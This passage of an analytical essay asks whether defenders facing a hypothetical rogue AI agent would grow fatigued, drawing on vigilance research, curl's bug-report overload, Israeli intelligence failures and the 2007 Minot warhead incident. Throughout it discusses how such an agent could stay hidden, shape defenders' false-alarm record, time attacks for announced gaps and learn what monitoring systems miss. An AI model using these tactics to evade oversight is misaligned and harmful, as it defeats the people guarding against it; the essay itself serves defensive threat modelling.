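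People can also set off many alarms without an attacker. One Danish police district received more than 900 reports of drones between 25 September and 3 October 2025 (B.T.'s *Midt- og Vestjyllands Politi har ikke fundet beviser for droner*, 2026). In Copenhagen, the police sent up a helicopter to look for drones, and an airport worker then reported the helicopter as another drone, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026).

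### Learning the wrong lesson without getting tired

Defenders who respond less after many false alarms may be tired, but they may also have learned from experience in a perfectly reasonable way. Suppose they start out thinking that one event in ten is hostile, and hold this belief about as firmly as if they had seen ten events, one of them hostile. Statisticians write such a belief as a Beta(1, 9) distribution. To update it, the defenders only have to count. After *n* more events, of which *h* were hostile, their estimate is

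(1 + *h*) / (10 + *n*).

After 90 harmless events in a row, the defenders' estimate has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, even though no one is tired or has forgotten what is at stake. But if an agent caused those events, it has shaped the record the defenders learned from.

Habituation can produce the same behaviour, so it may be hard to tell from outside why a team has stopped reacting. The alerts that came to nothing in Israel before the war of October 1973 could have weakened later reactions through either habituation or learning. Rest may help a tired analyst, but an analyst who has learned from the 90 events will still put the chance at 1 percent afterwards, so the remedies differ.

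This kind of learning doesn't defeat the survival claim by itself. If missing an attack is a million times worse than a false alarm, defenders should respond even to an event with no evidence either way, until their estimate of the chance that such an event is an attack falls below about one in a million. That would take about a million harmless events, or a thousand years at 1,000 a year. Budgets could shift much sooner, because a tenfold fall in the estimate makes a response seem a tenth as valuable compared with spending on pandemics or floods.

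The defenders are wrong to treat past events as a fair sample of future ones, because a patient agent would make sure that the early events were harmless. Suppose the defenders think there is a 10 percent chance that such an agent exists, and would expect to see 90 harmless events whether it does or not. Those events then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate should stay at 10 percent. But defenders who reason this way can never be reassured by a quiet period, so they would have no reason to stand down even if there were no agent. They need evidence that would look different depending on whether the agent exists, and they are more likely to get it by searching for the agent than by waiting for its next move.

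### Cheap checks and pooled evidence

Defenders can often avoid acting on a false alarm by doing a small investigation first. In 2025 a security system at a European Union research centre in Italy that has a nuclear facility produced dozens of drone alerts. Investigators traced them to a phone signal booster in a nearby house (RBC-Ukraine, *Russian drones spotted near EU nuclear facility were just false alarm*, 2025).

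Suppose a check on any of the same 1,000 events uses a hundredth of the resources of a response, clears 95 percent of harmless events and wrongly clears 5 percent of hostile ones. Checking them all uses the resources of ten responses and leaves about 50 events that need a response. The total is equivalent to about 60 responses, instead of the 1,000 needed to respond to every event. The defenders also respond to 95 percent of hostile events, compared with 68 percent when they rank events on modest evidence.

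When survival is at stake, however, even a cleared event may deserve a response. The likelihood ratio of a clearance is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, which is above the threshold of 0.01. The defenders could safely ignore cleared events only if the check missed fewer than about one hostile event in 100. They could spend their remaining 240 responses on the cleared events that still look worst. Some checks also take a lot of work. The Danish district that received 900 reports quickly attributed many of them to helicopters, planes or satellites, but it investigated others in depth and still couldn't rule out illegal drones.

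Defenders can also pool evidence across incidents, which makes salami tactics less effective. Suppose 20 incidents each leave a trace that is 1.5 times as likely if a single rogue agent is behind all of them as it is if none is. One such trace is very weak evidence, but if the traces are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 3,300. That would raise the probability of an agent from one in 10,000 to about 25 percent.

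The traces have to be independent, however. Anyone who had treated the dozens of alerts in Italy as separate pieces of evidence would have become very confident in an attack that never happened. The evidence is also scattered among companies and countries. The RAND participants noted that the US government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the agent's behaviour. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (Maass, 2025) proposes new legal mechanisms that would let states identify attackers and enforce the law together across borders.

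### How hard an attacker can push

An agent also has to decide how much harm to do, and a strong attack would probably unite the defenders against it. Once players in all four runs of RAND's exercise knew that rogue AI agents had caused the 26 deaths, they wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and looked for ways to attack the agents.

Weak attacks drain very little of the defenders' resources. If an incident costs them $100 million, the agent needs about 1,000 incidents a year to use up 0.1 percent of the world's output, and each one might expose the agent. Even if the chance of discovery is 0.1 percent per incident, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of getting through all 1,000 undetected. Maass warns that frequent or brazen steps also make an attacker's aims look unlimited, which gives the victim a reason to make large sacrifices.

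Between these extremes, the agent would have to guess where the defenders' threshold lies. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union misjudged the threshold in Cuba, where it kept adding to its presence, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. He suggests a country can discourage small challenges by sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to. Defenders could do something similar by thoroughly investigating a random 5 percent of minor incidents. An agent that caused 90 of them would have only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding investigation entirely, though investigators would still have to recognise what they found.

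Gannon and colleagues argue in Lawfare that Russia's methods short of war have often been ineffective, and that Russia used them because it was relatively weak. A rogue agent might do no better. But in their 2024 model, building up the capacity for low-level conflict can backfire by provoking a challenger into open war. An agent that could no longer harass the defenders safely might attack openly while it still could. Defenders with more resources would probably prefer an open attack to decades of ambiguity, unless the agent had already gained enough to win.

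An agent may be safest if it causes no incidents at all. Ordinary faults and mistaken reports would still fill the record with harmless events, and the agent would not risk discovery by staging its own. But it could not control how many there were, and if a simple check traced one to a signal booster, the defenders would be better prepared for the next.

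## Security fatigue in people and organisations

Checking alerts and pooling evidence work only while somebody is paying attention. When people stop, the usual explanation is fatigue, a word that covers several problems. Attention drops during a long watch. People stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. They give up when they face too many decisions, and a team can receive more work than it has hours for. A rogue AI agent could exploit any of these problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

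### Giving up on security

The term "security fatigue" became widely known through a 2016 study by Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues at NIST. They interviewed 40 ordinary computer users about their online activities and what they knew of security tools. The interviews took place around Washington and in central Pennsylvania between January and March 2011 (McNeil, 2016, *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*). None of the planned questions concerned fatigue, yet more than half of the participants alluded to it. One had stopped paying attention to warnings because people "get weary from being bombarded" (NIST, *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*).

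The researchers think that people who have to make more security decisions than they can manage grow tired of deciding. They start to feel resigned and out of control, then put decisions off, take the easiest option or ignore the rules. Theofanos pointed out that people once had to remember one password at work and now had 25 or 30.

Forty interviews can show that this weariness exists and how people describe it, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample of 40, a figure just over half would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and people from two parts of the eastern United States don't represent computer users in general. The interviews also didn't measure whether weary participants behaved less safely than the others. Since the interviewers didn't ask about fatigue, participants who never mentioned it may have been just as tired.

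Some of the participants' reasons had little to do with tiredness. Many thought they were too unimportant for anyone to attack. Some left security to their bank or someone with more experience, and some doubted they could protect themselves when large organisations couldn't. Proof that a rogue agent threatened everyone would remove the first reason, but perhaps not the other two, because people could easily think that stopping a rogue AI is the government's job, or that nobody can do it.

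The idea that making decisions tires people resembles the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited store that effort uses up. Large attempts to replicate the theory's main effect have had mostly disappointing results. A project with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants failed to find the effect, though Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the task meant to tire participants wasn't tiring enough. In the original task, participants got into the habit of crossing out every letter *e* and then had to resist it, but the replication left out the habit-forming step.

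*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants. At that size, a randomly chosen "depleted" person does worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 53 percent of the time. The largest project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), had 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, and found an effect of 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Englert and Bertrams think even this project leaves the question open, as they write in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (2021).

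These experiments test effects within a single session, so they don't rule out weariness that builds up over years. But they give reason to doubt that resigned people have used up a limited mental resource. Resignation may be closer to a judgement that the effort isn't worth it, which people can revise. NIST recommends giving people fewer security decisions, making the right choice simple and designing systems consistently. A government could do most of this without persuading anyone that the danger is greater than they thought.

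### Watching for something that rarely happens

The classic experiments on vigilance come from the Second World War, when British radar operators were missing submarines towards the end of their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. They got only slightly worse over the last hour of the two-hour test.

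Psychologists still disagree about the cause of this decline. One view is that a dull task lets the mind wander. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), argue instead that continuous watching wears people down because it takes so much effort. Part of the decline may also come from a growing reluctance to report signals. As watchers learn how rare signals are, they become less willing to report one, so they catch fewer even if they see as well as before.

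It is also uncertain how far the results apply to real work. Mackworth's participants worked alone on a meaningless task, and researchers have had more trouble finding the same decline among trained staff doing their own jobs. Where the decline does occur, it can be fairly easy to prevent. Mackworth's participants kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. That schedule takes twice as many people, but defenders could probably provide them if they have more resources than the agent.

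Rest helps less when people miss things because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a find.

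Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand, because people who answer "no" almost every time get into a rhythm. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then allowed the same corrections with images closer to real luggage X-rays, but most of the effect remained.

The effect also occurs among professionals whose mistakes can kill. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases were cancer.

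This is more worrying for defenders than the decline Mackworth found, because an agent can make its attacks as rare as it likes. But defenders can give analysts more to find. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners supplied with targets and lets managers measure how often they miss them. A monitoring centre could plant harmless simulated attacks in the same way. Analysts would spend some of their time on the simulations, which would have to be similar enough to what a rogue agent would really do.

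### Warnings that people stop seeing

Habituation to warnings can begin quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports brain scans of 25 people taken while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance and colleagues, 2018) followed this process for longer. Brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention to the warnings fell, partly recovered overnight and then fell again. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their phones, and some of the apps asked for alarming permissions. Participants heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

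However, people don't seem to come to ignore every warning. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Firefox users clicked past only 7 percent of the warnings about malicious software and 9 percent of those about fraudulent websites. Chrome users clicked past 70 percent of the warnings about faulty encryption certificates, which usually have an innocent cause. Firefox users, who saw a different design of the certificate warning, clicked past 33 percent. So a warning's design and how often it has been right seem to strongly affect whether people heed it, though their clicks alone can't show whether they ignore warnings because of habituation or the rational learning described earlier.

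Tornado warnings are a better comparison for a threat to life. About three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal.

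Survey results conflict on whether false alarms change what people do. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no such relationship. Their respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed there were many false alarms were *more* likely to take shelter. People may exaggerate their caution in a survey, a bias that casualty figures don't have. But places with many false alarms could differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter's statistics didn't capture.

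If Simmons and Sutter are right, even people who know that a tornado can kill them respond less well after false alarms. A rise of a quarter in deaths is a serious failure of a warning system, but a rogue agent much weaker than its opponents would need to do more damage than that, or find the few places where a lapse would be decisive.

### More alerts than working hours

Rested and attentive staff can still have too much to do. Large organisations have security operations centres, where analysts watch the network for signs of an attack. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21. Most of the alerts these workers dealt with led to nothing. In many cases the software had correctly detected something unusual, such as an administrator moving a large number of files, but there was a legitimate explanation. A more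 sensitive detector wouldn't help with these, because the analyst has to know, or find out, what is normal in that organisation.

Samples this small can't establish how many alerts the typical analyst ignores. Larger surveys exist, but many come from companies that sell software for sorting alerts and so have an interest in reporting a high number.

Better measurements come from doctors' offices, where Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians whose computer system reminded them about tests and treatments. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the odds that they would accept one fell by about 30 percent. But when the clinic introduced new reminders, the response to them didn't decline over the following months. This looks like overload, which depends on how much arrives at once, rather than habituation. To overload a team, an attacker has to trigger many alerts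 in a short time, and that kind of activity attracts attention.

Defenders could let AI sort the alerts, since software doesn't get bored and a defender with more computing power can run many copies. But its human supervisors would then have a harder version of Mackworth's task, because they would be watching for the rare occasions when a usually reliable system is wrong. A rogue agent might also learn what the system misses. If every centre uses the same model, an attack that gets past it once may get past it everywhere.

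### Do higher stakes cure the problem?

The survival claim assumes that high stakes keep people alert. Experimenters can't make humanity's survival depend on a task, but they can pay volunteers to do it well. In *Reward Reveals Dissociable Aspects of Sustained Attention* (2014), Esterman and colleagues showed people photographs that faded continuously into one another. Participants had to press a key for each city, which appeared about nine times out of ten, and do nothing for the occasional mountain. Paying them for good performance made them more accurate and steadier overall, but they still got worse during the session about as quickly as people who weren't paid.

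One possible reason is that each correct answer earned a little, so there was less left to win as the session went on. Esterman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. Participants started a ten-minute task with $18. In one version they lost a little for each mistake, and their performance declined as usual. In the other they lost the whole $18 if they responded wrongly to one target, which always appeared towards the end. Performance declined less in this version, mainly among people who did it second and already had some practice.

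Existential stakes are more like the second version, since one failure could be fatal. The result therefore gives the survival claim some support, but it falls well short of what defenders would need. The danger only reduced the decline, and those participants knew that the critical target was coming within minutes, whereas analysts waiting for a rogue agent wouldn't know whether it would attack this year, in twenty years or at all.

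Tired people can recover when the stakes suddenly rise. Hopstaken and colleagues (2015) kept volunteers at a demanding memory task for two hours, during which their performance, pupil size and an electrical brain response linked to attention all declined. When the experimenters then increased the rewards, all three rose again. Tired defenders can probably recover in an emergency too, but someone has to tell them that it is one, because an agent that stays hidden won't alert them.

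Rewards work best against the tendency to miss rare targets. In *Homo Economicus in Visual Search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often a target appeared and how much people earned for finding it. When the payment was high enough, people detected rare targets again, largely because they answered "yes" more readily. As a result, they also reported more targets that weren't there.

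That side effect can be large. In the earlier example of bell-shaped suspicion scores, hostile events scored on average one standard deviation higher than harmless ones. Analysts who flag 50 of every 1,000 harmless events would then catch about 26 percent of hostile ones. To catch 90 percent, they would have to flag about 610 harmless events per 1,000. Greater stakes would justify this change and might well cause it, but the analysts would then face roughly twelve times as many false alarms, replacing one kind of fatigue with another.

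### Pandemic fatigue

The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether whole societies tire of protecting themselves from a danger everyone knows about. In March 2020, British officials argued against imposing restrictions too early because they expected people to get tired of them. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury reject this idea in *Pandemic Fatigue?* (2021). They point to surveys in which more than nine in ten people in Britain were still following most of the rules after many months, although a large number were suffering for it.

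Reicher and Drury think the public looked more careless than it was because the news showed crowded beaches rather than the millions of people who stayed at home. Where adherence really was low, they blame a lack of means rather than will. Many infected people didn't isolate themselves, for example, but people on low incomes were much less able to stay away from work, and telling them to try harder wouldn't have replaced their lost pay.

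Petherick and colleagues (2021) found some fatigue in a larger set of countries. Their paper, *A Worldwide Assessment of Changes in Adherence to COVID-19 Protective Behaviours and Hypothesized Pandemic Fatigue*, draws on surveys of about 240,000 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020. Allowing for changes in the pandemic itself, they found that physical distancing declined gradually. Mask wearing increased over the same months. The decline in distancing was smaller in countries where people trusted one another more.

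The two accounts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most people can keep following the rules while average compliance falls slightly, and people can tire of avoiding friends without tiring of masks. Both sets of surveys rely on self-reports, which probably overstate compliance, but this would hide a decline only if people exaggerated more over time.

For defenders against a rogue agent, this suggests that easy precautions can become habits and even grow stronger, while precautions that disrupt people's lives slowly lose support. It also suggests checking what people can afford before concluding that they have stopped caring. The British case shows that leaders can do harm if they hold back a measure because they assume people will tire of it. A rogue agent would benefit from that assumption even if it was false.

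### The maintainers who read AI-written bug reports

False bug reports were an earlier example of how attackers can use up a defender's resources. Bug reports have since become more accurate, but the people who read them are more overloaded than before. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with roughly thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A small team maintains it, led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg.

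The curl team ran a bug bounty for six years, paying outsiders to report security flaws. People began submitting plausible AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of valid submissions fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, as Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. The team shut the bounty down on 1 February 2026.

In March the bad reports almost stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15 or 16 percent, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. But the number of reports had doubled since 2025. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first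 time.

Accurate reports therefore exhausted the team at least as much as false ones had. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), the team can't simply stop reading them because they describe real flaws, and ignoring those flaws would be a "betrayal" of curl's users. Some of the maintainers also have contracts to keep curl secure. The maintainers keep working because they feel how much depends on them, and this sense of responsibility also makes them easy to overload.

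Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl project would take a month off, accepting no vulnerability reports in July except from customers who paid for support. He expected that attackers probably wouldn't rest, and the team would read about any emergency in August. This may well be sensible for an ordinary software project, since a maintainer who burns out is gone for longer than a month. But it was a publicly announced gap in the defence, and a patient adversary could have timed an attack for it.

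The rest didn't reduce the flow of reports. In October, curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, and a member of its security team stepped down. Stenberg mentioned the resignation in his weekly email of 16 October 2026 without giving a reason. The following week, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to his email of 24 October. The team decided to handle minor vulnerabilities in public from 26 October so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. He accepts that the new policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed.

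The team also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. On 5 November an automated service from the AI company Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. As Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. The new standard is a reasonable way to save effort for what matters. It is also an example of a defender's threshold rising under pressure, and someone outside the project couldn't easily tell whether the maintainers had set it in the right place.

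Other projects have had similar trouble. Afroz and colleagues analysed more than two million code submissions and issues from 294 projects and found that, in 2025, projects received more submissions than earlier trends predicted and accepted a smaller share of them, especially from one-time contributors. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work. The largest projects also reported the most low-quality submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though large teams might seem better able to share the load.

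Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Reports involving AI rose from 0.7 percent of the total in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the valid share grew by almost five percentage points per quarter. Yet maintainers took about 0.9 fewer actions per report on bugs that AI had discovered. They may still distrust AI because of earlier bad reports, which would be a problem now that the reports have improved. But AI-involved reports also tend to be more complete, so maintainers may have less to ask about.

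The people who find the bugs could do more of this work themselves. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes judging AI bug-hunting by accepted fixes per hour of maintainer time, rather than possible bugs found per dollar. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This works with researchers who want to help, but a rogue agent trying to exhaust the maintainers would have no reason to check its reports first.

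An attacker exploited a maintainer's exhaustion at XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, whereas nobody is known to have tried to exhaust curl's maintainers. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after XZ Utils almost alone for years. In 2022, previously unknown accounts complained about his slow progress, and he replied that he had long-term mental health problems. A helpful newcomer using the name Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work, then hid a back door in the versions released in February and March 2024. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it within weeks because he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. The attack failed, after the attacker had spent more than two years on it.

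For now curl is coping. Its reports fell to eight in one week of November, none of them a real vulnerability, and more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record for the project, according to Stenberg's email of 21 November. Afroz and colleagues fear that overwhelmed projects will shut out newcomers and slowly decline, but curl's decision to work in public seems to have attracted newcomers. In the week to 5 December, another 25 findings arrived from Anthropic's service, and the team postponed them all until after a release due the following Wednesday, according to his latest email. Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing what the newcomers send. That work is hard to skip, because an attacker can join a project that badly needs help by offering to contribute.

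## Failures of vigilance under a known mortal threat

Curl's maintainers are programmers, and watching for enemies is only part of their work. Armies and nuclear commands employ some people almost entirely to keep watch, and those people know that a lapse could kill thousands or destroy a country. If high stakes keep anyone alert, they should keep these people alert.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had warned of the attack only at 4:30 that morning, and he expected it at 6 p.m. Most of the reservists Israel relied on to hold its borders were still at home. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

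Israel had reacted more strongly to an earlier scare. In the spring of 1973, reports pointed to an Egyptian attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on an alert that lasted into August. No attack came. Histories of the war commonly put the cost of the alert at about $10 million, roughly a thousandth of Israel's annual GDP. Historians disagree about whether Egypt was bluffing or had postponed a real attack, but Zeira seemed to the army to have been right.

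Egypt began another large exercise on 1 October. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that military intelligence received numerous warnings over the following days. Intelligence analysts thought the troops in Egypt were on an exercise like earlier ones and the troops in Syria were deployed defensively. On 5 October they still rated war as "low probability". The commission traced the mistake largely to a belief known as "the conception", which was out of date by October. The belief was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

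A fixed belief explains this failure better than habituation to the repeated exercises and the costly alert does. People usually respond again when a familiar signal changes, and this one had changed. The commission noted that the forces at the front were larger than ever before. It also faulted Zeira for not fully disclosing that Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. An exercise would hardly require those families to leave. Zeira had been in his post for only a year, so he had had less time than many of his analysts to get used to false alarms, yet the commission singled him out for his certainty.

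The exercises still mattered, because they gave believers in the conception an innocent explanation for the troops. The quiet spring probably strengthened the belief too, though it shouldn't have done so by much. If officers had thought the conception 70 percent likely to be right, and had expected an even chance of a quiet spring if it was wrong, their confidence should have risen to about 82 percent, leaving an 18 percent chance that it was wrong.

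Even an officer who thought war unlikely had good reason to mobilise. If calling up the reserves costs a thousandth of a year's output, as the spring alert did, and being caught unprepared costs an extra tenth, mobilising is worthwhile when the chance of war is above 1 percent. "Low probability" could easily mean more than that. Mobilising also carried a political risk, since Israel didn't want to look like the aggressor. The commission still concluded that Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday 5 October, even with the enemy's intentions unclear.

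Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, took some reassurance from the silence of secret listening devices in Egypt, which they trusted to reveal any move towards war. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) recounts the historian Uri Bar-Joseph's finding that the devices were switched off. Egypt had found one of them some months earlier, and officials limited the use of the rest to protect them. Only Zeira could order them switched on.

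Israel was still determined to defend itself. Meir ordered full mobilisation on the Saturday morning, and the commission found that the army called up its reserves at unprecedented speed and stopped the invasion. But even the shock of the invasion didn't produce lasting vigilance. Five years later, the state comptroller reviewed the army's conduct in a short campaign in Lebanon and concluded that conditions were the same as in 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.

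### Israel in 2023

Fifty years and a day after that attack, Hamas-led militants broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Militants in Gaza had fired rockets at Israel for more than twenty years, and crowds had rioted at the border fence for long periods. Israel had answered with interceptor missiles and a barrier full of sensors. More than a year before the breakout, its intelligence services had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, but officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities.

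The last warnings began on the evening of 5 October, when people in Gaza started gradually activating 45 Israeli SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025), citing an inquiry by the Shin Bet security service into its own conduct, reports that agents dismissed the activity because a similar number had come into use a year before. At 3.03 a.m. on 7 October, however, the service alerted other agencies that the activity might point to an attack. Its chief briefed his deputies at 4.30, and the service sent a small team south. The attack began about two hours later.

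One harmless precedent was a poor reason to dismiss the SIM cards. By the counting formula given earlier, a single harmless event lowers a 10 percent estimate only to about 9 percent. But the precedent was enough to convince agents who already believed that Hamas didn't want a war.

In February 2025, the Israeli army published a summary of its investigation, which described a decades-long "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Officers had thought Hamas was pragmatic and wanted to keep governing Gaza in relative calm. They considered rockets and mortars the main threat, Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports. The army also found that it had concentrated on other fronts, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, and had relied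 too much on intelligence and barriers (Dawn, 2025).

Overconfidence in technology helps to explain why so few soldiers were at the barrier when it failed. But the army acknowledged that the barrier was meant to control protests and stop small infiltrations, not a large surprise attack. Relying on it made sense only to people who expected no such attack, so the mistaken theory of Hamas seems to have come before the overconfidence. Fatigue explains less than either. The Shin Bet's staff noticed the SIM cards and sent out a warning in the middle of the night, which tired or inattentive people might not have done. Their superiors responded, but far too weakly.

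Years of harassment probably did contribute by teaching Israel to expect the wrong kind of attack, since its army had spent two decades becoming good at dealing with rockets and riots. This differs from the harassment claim because Israel didn't lower its guard by growing tired of Hamas's attacks. Hamas may have achieved more by holding back. It stayed out when Israel fought another Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and many Israeli officials took this as proof that Hamas was deterred. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports the army's conclusion that this restraint was a deliberate deception and that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, thought success depended on total surprise.

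However, the army was investigating itself, and PBS notes that it released only a summary. An institution can more easily admit to a decades-long misunderstanding than to negligence by particular officers. Still, the main findings agree with those of the Agranat Commission, an independent inquiry into an earlier war, which also found underestimation of the enemy, missed warnings and poor preparation (Center for Israel Education, 2025).

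As in 1973, Israelis were ready to fight once they knew they had to. The army called up about 300,000 reservists within days.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

The US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads in 2007 with no enemy distracting it. It was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana after removing their warheads. The missiles travelled in sets of six, one set under each wing of a B-52 bomber. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff at Minot replaced one of the sets due to leave on 30 August, but didn't update the documents that crews worked from. The crews collected the original set, which still had its warheads.

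Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside, so four groups were supposed to check what was in them: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the bomber's own crew. None did so properly. The bomber's crew inspected only the unarmed set, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. After the flight, the warheads sat unnoticed at Barksdale for another nine hours, until a crew there followed the procedure and found them.

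If each of four independent checks misses an error one time in ten, all four will miss it once in 10,000 times. But these checks weren't independent, because everyone had the same documents and thought the missiles were unarmed. If each group trusts the one before it, the chance that all four miss an error rises to one in ten.

The crews had gradually become careless. They were supposed to verify everything in the storage building before anyone touched a missile, which should have taken about 45 minutes, but they had begun attaching the tow vehicle while the check was still going on. Placards and orange cones had once marked unarmed missiles, but by 2007 Minot used a sheet of paper instead. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record each time bomber weapons changed hands. The board found that nobody above the base's own command had properly reviewed these shortcuts, and inspectors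 had failed to notice them.

The Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, looked for deeper causes. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), describes how the Air Force turned to conventional wars after the Soviet Union collapsed. Between 1990 and 2007, funding for strategic forces fell by roughly 65 percent after inflation, while the number of nuclear delivery system types fell by only 35 percent. In 1992, ten of a bomber crew's twelve training flights were for nuclear missions. By 2006, new crews commonly arrived qualified only for conventional missions. Inspectors had once come without notice, but most now came on published dates, so units prepared hard for each visit and relaxed afterwards.

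Some of this was a sensible response to a smaller danger, but national leaders had never lowered the official standard for nuclear weapons, which was zero defects. Schlesinger told reporters that people had thought the nuclear mission "could take care of itself" (Stars and Stripes, 2009). The task force found that most of the changes had seemed unremarkable at the time and that officials had received warnings about their combined effect for fifteen years. Hans Kristensen argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* that the task force had drifted from fixing the problem to promoting nuclear weapons. His criticism is a reason for caution about the task force's call for a larger role for nuclear forces, but the fact that checks were skipped doesn't depend on the task force's opinion.

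This case fits part of the harassment claim, since the Air Force's money and attention moved to problems that looked more pressing. But a long quiet period and two wars elsewhere were enough to cause that shift without any harassment. A rogue AI agent could wait for similar conditions.

### Warning crews who kept watching

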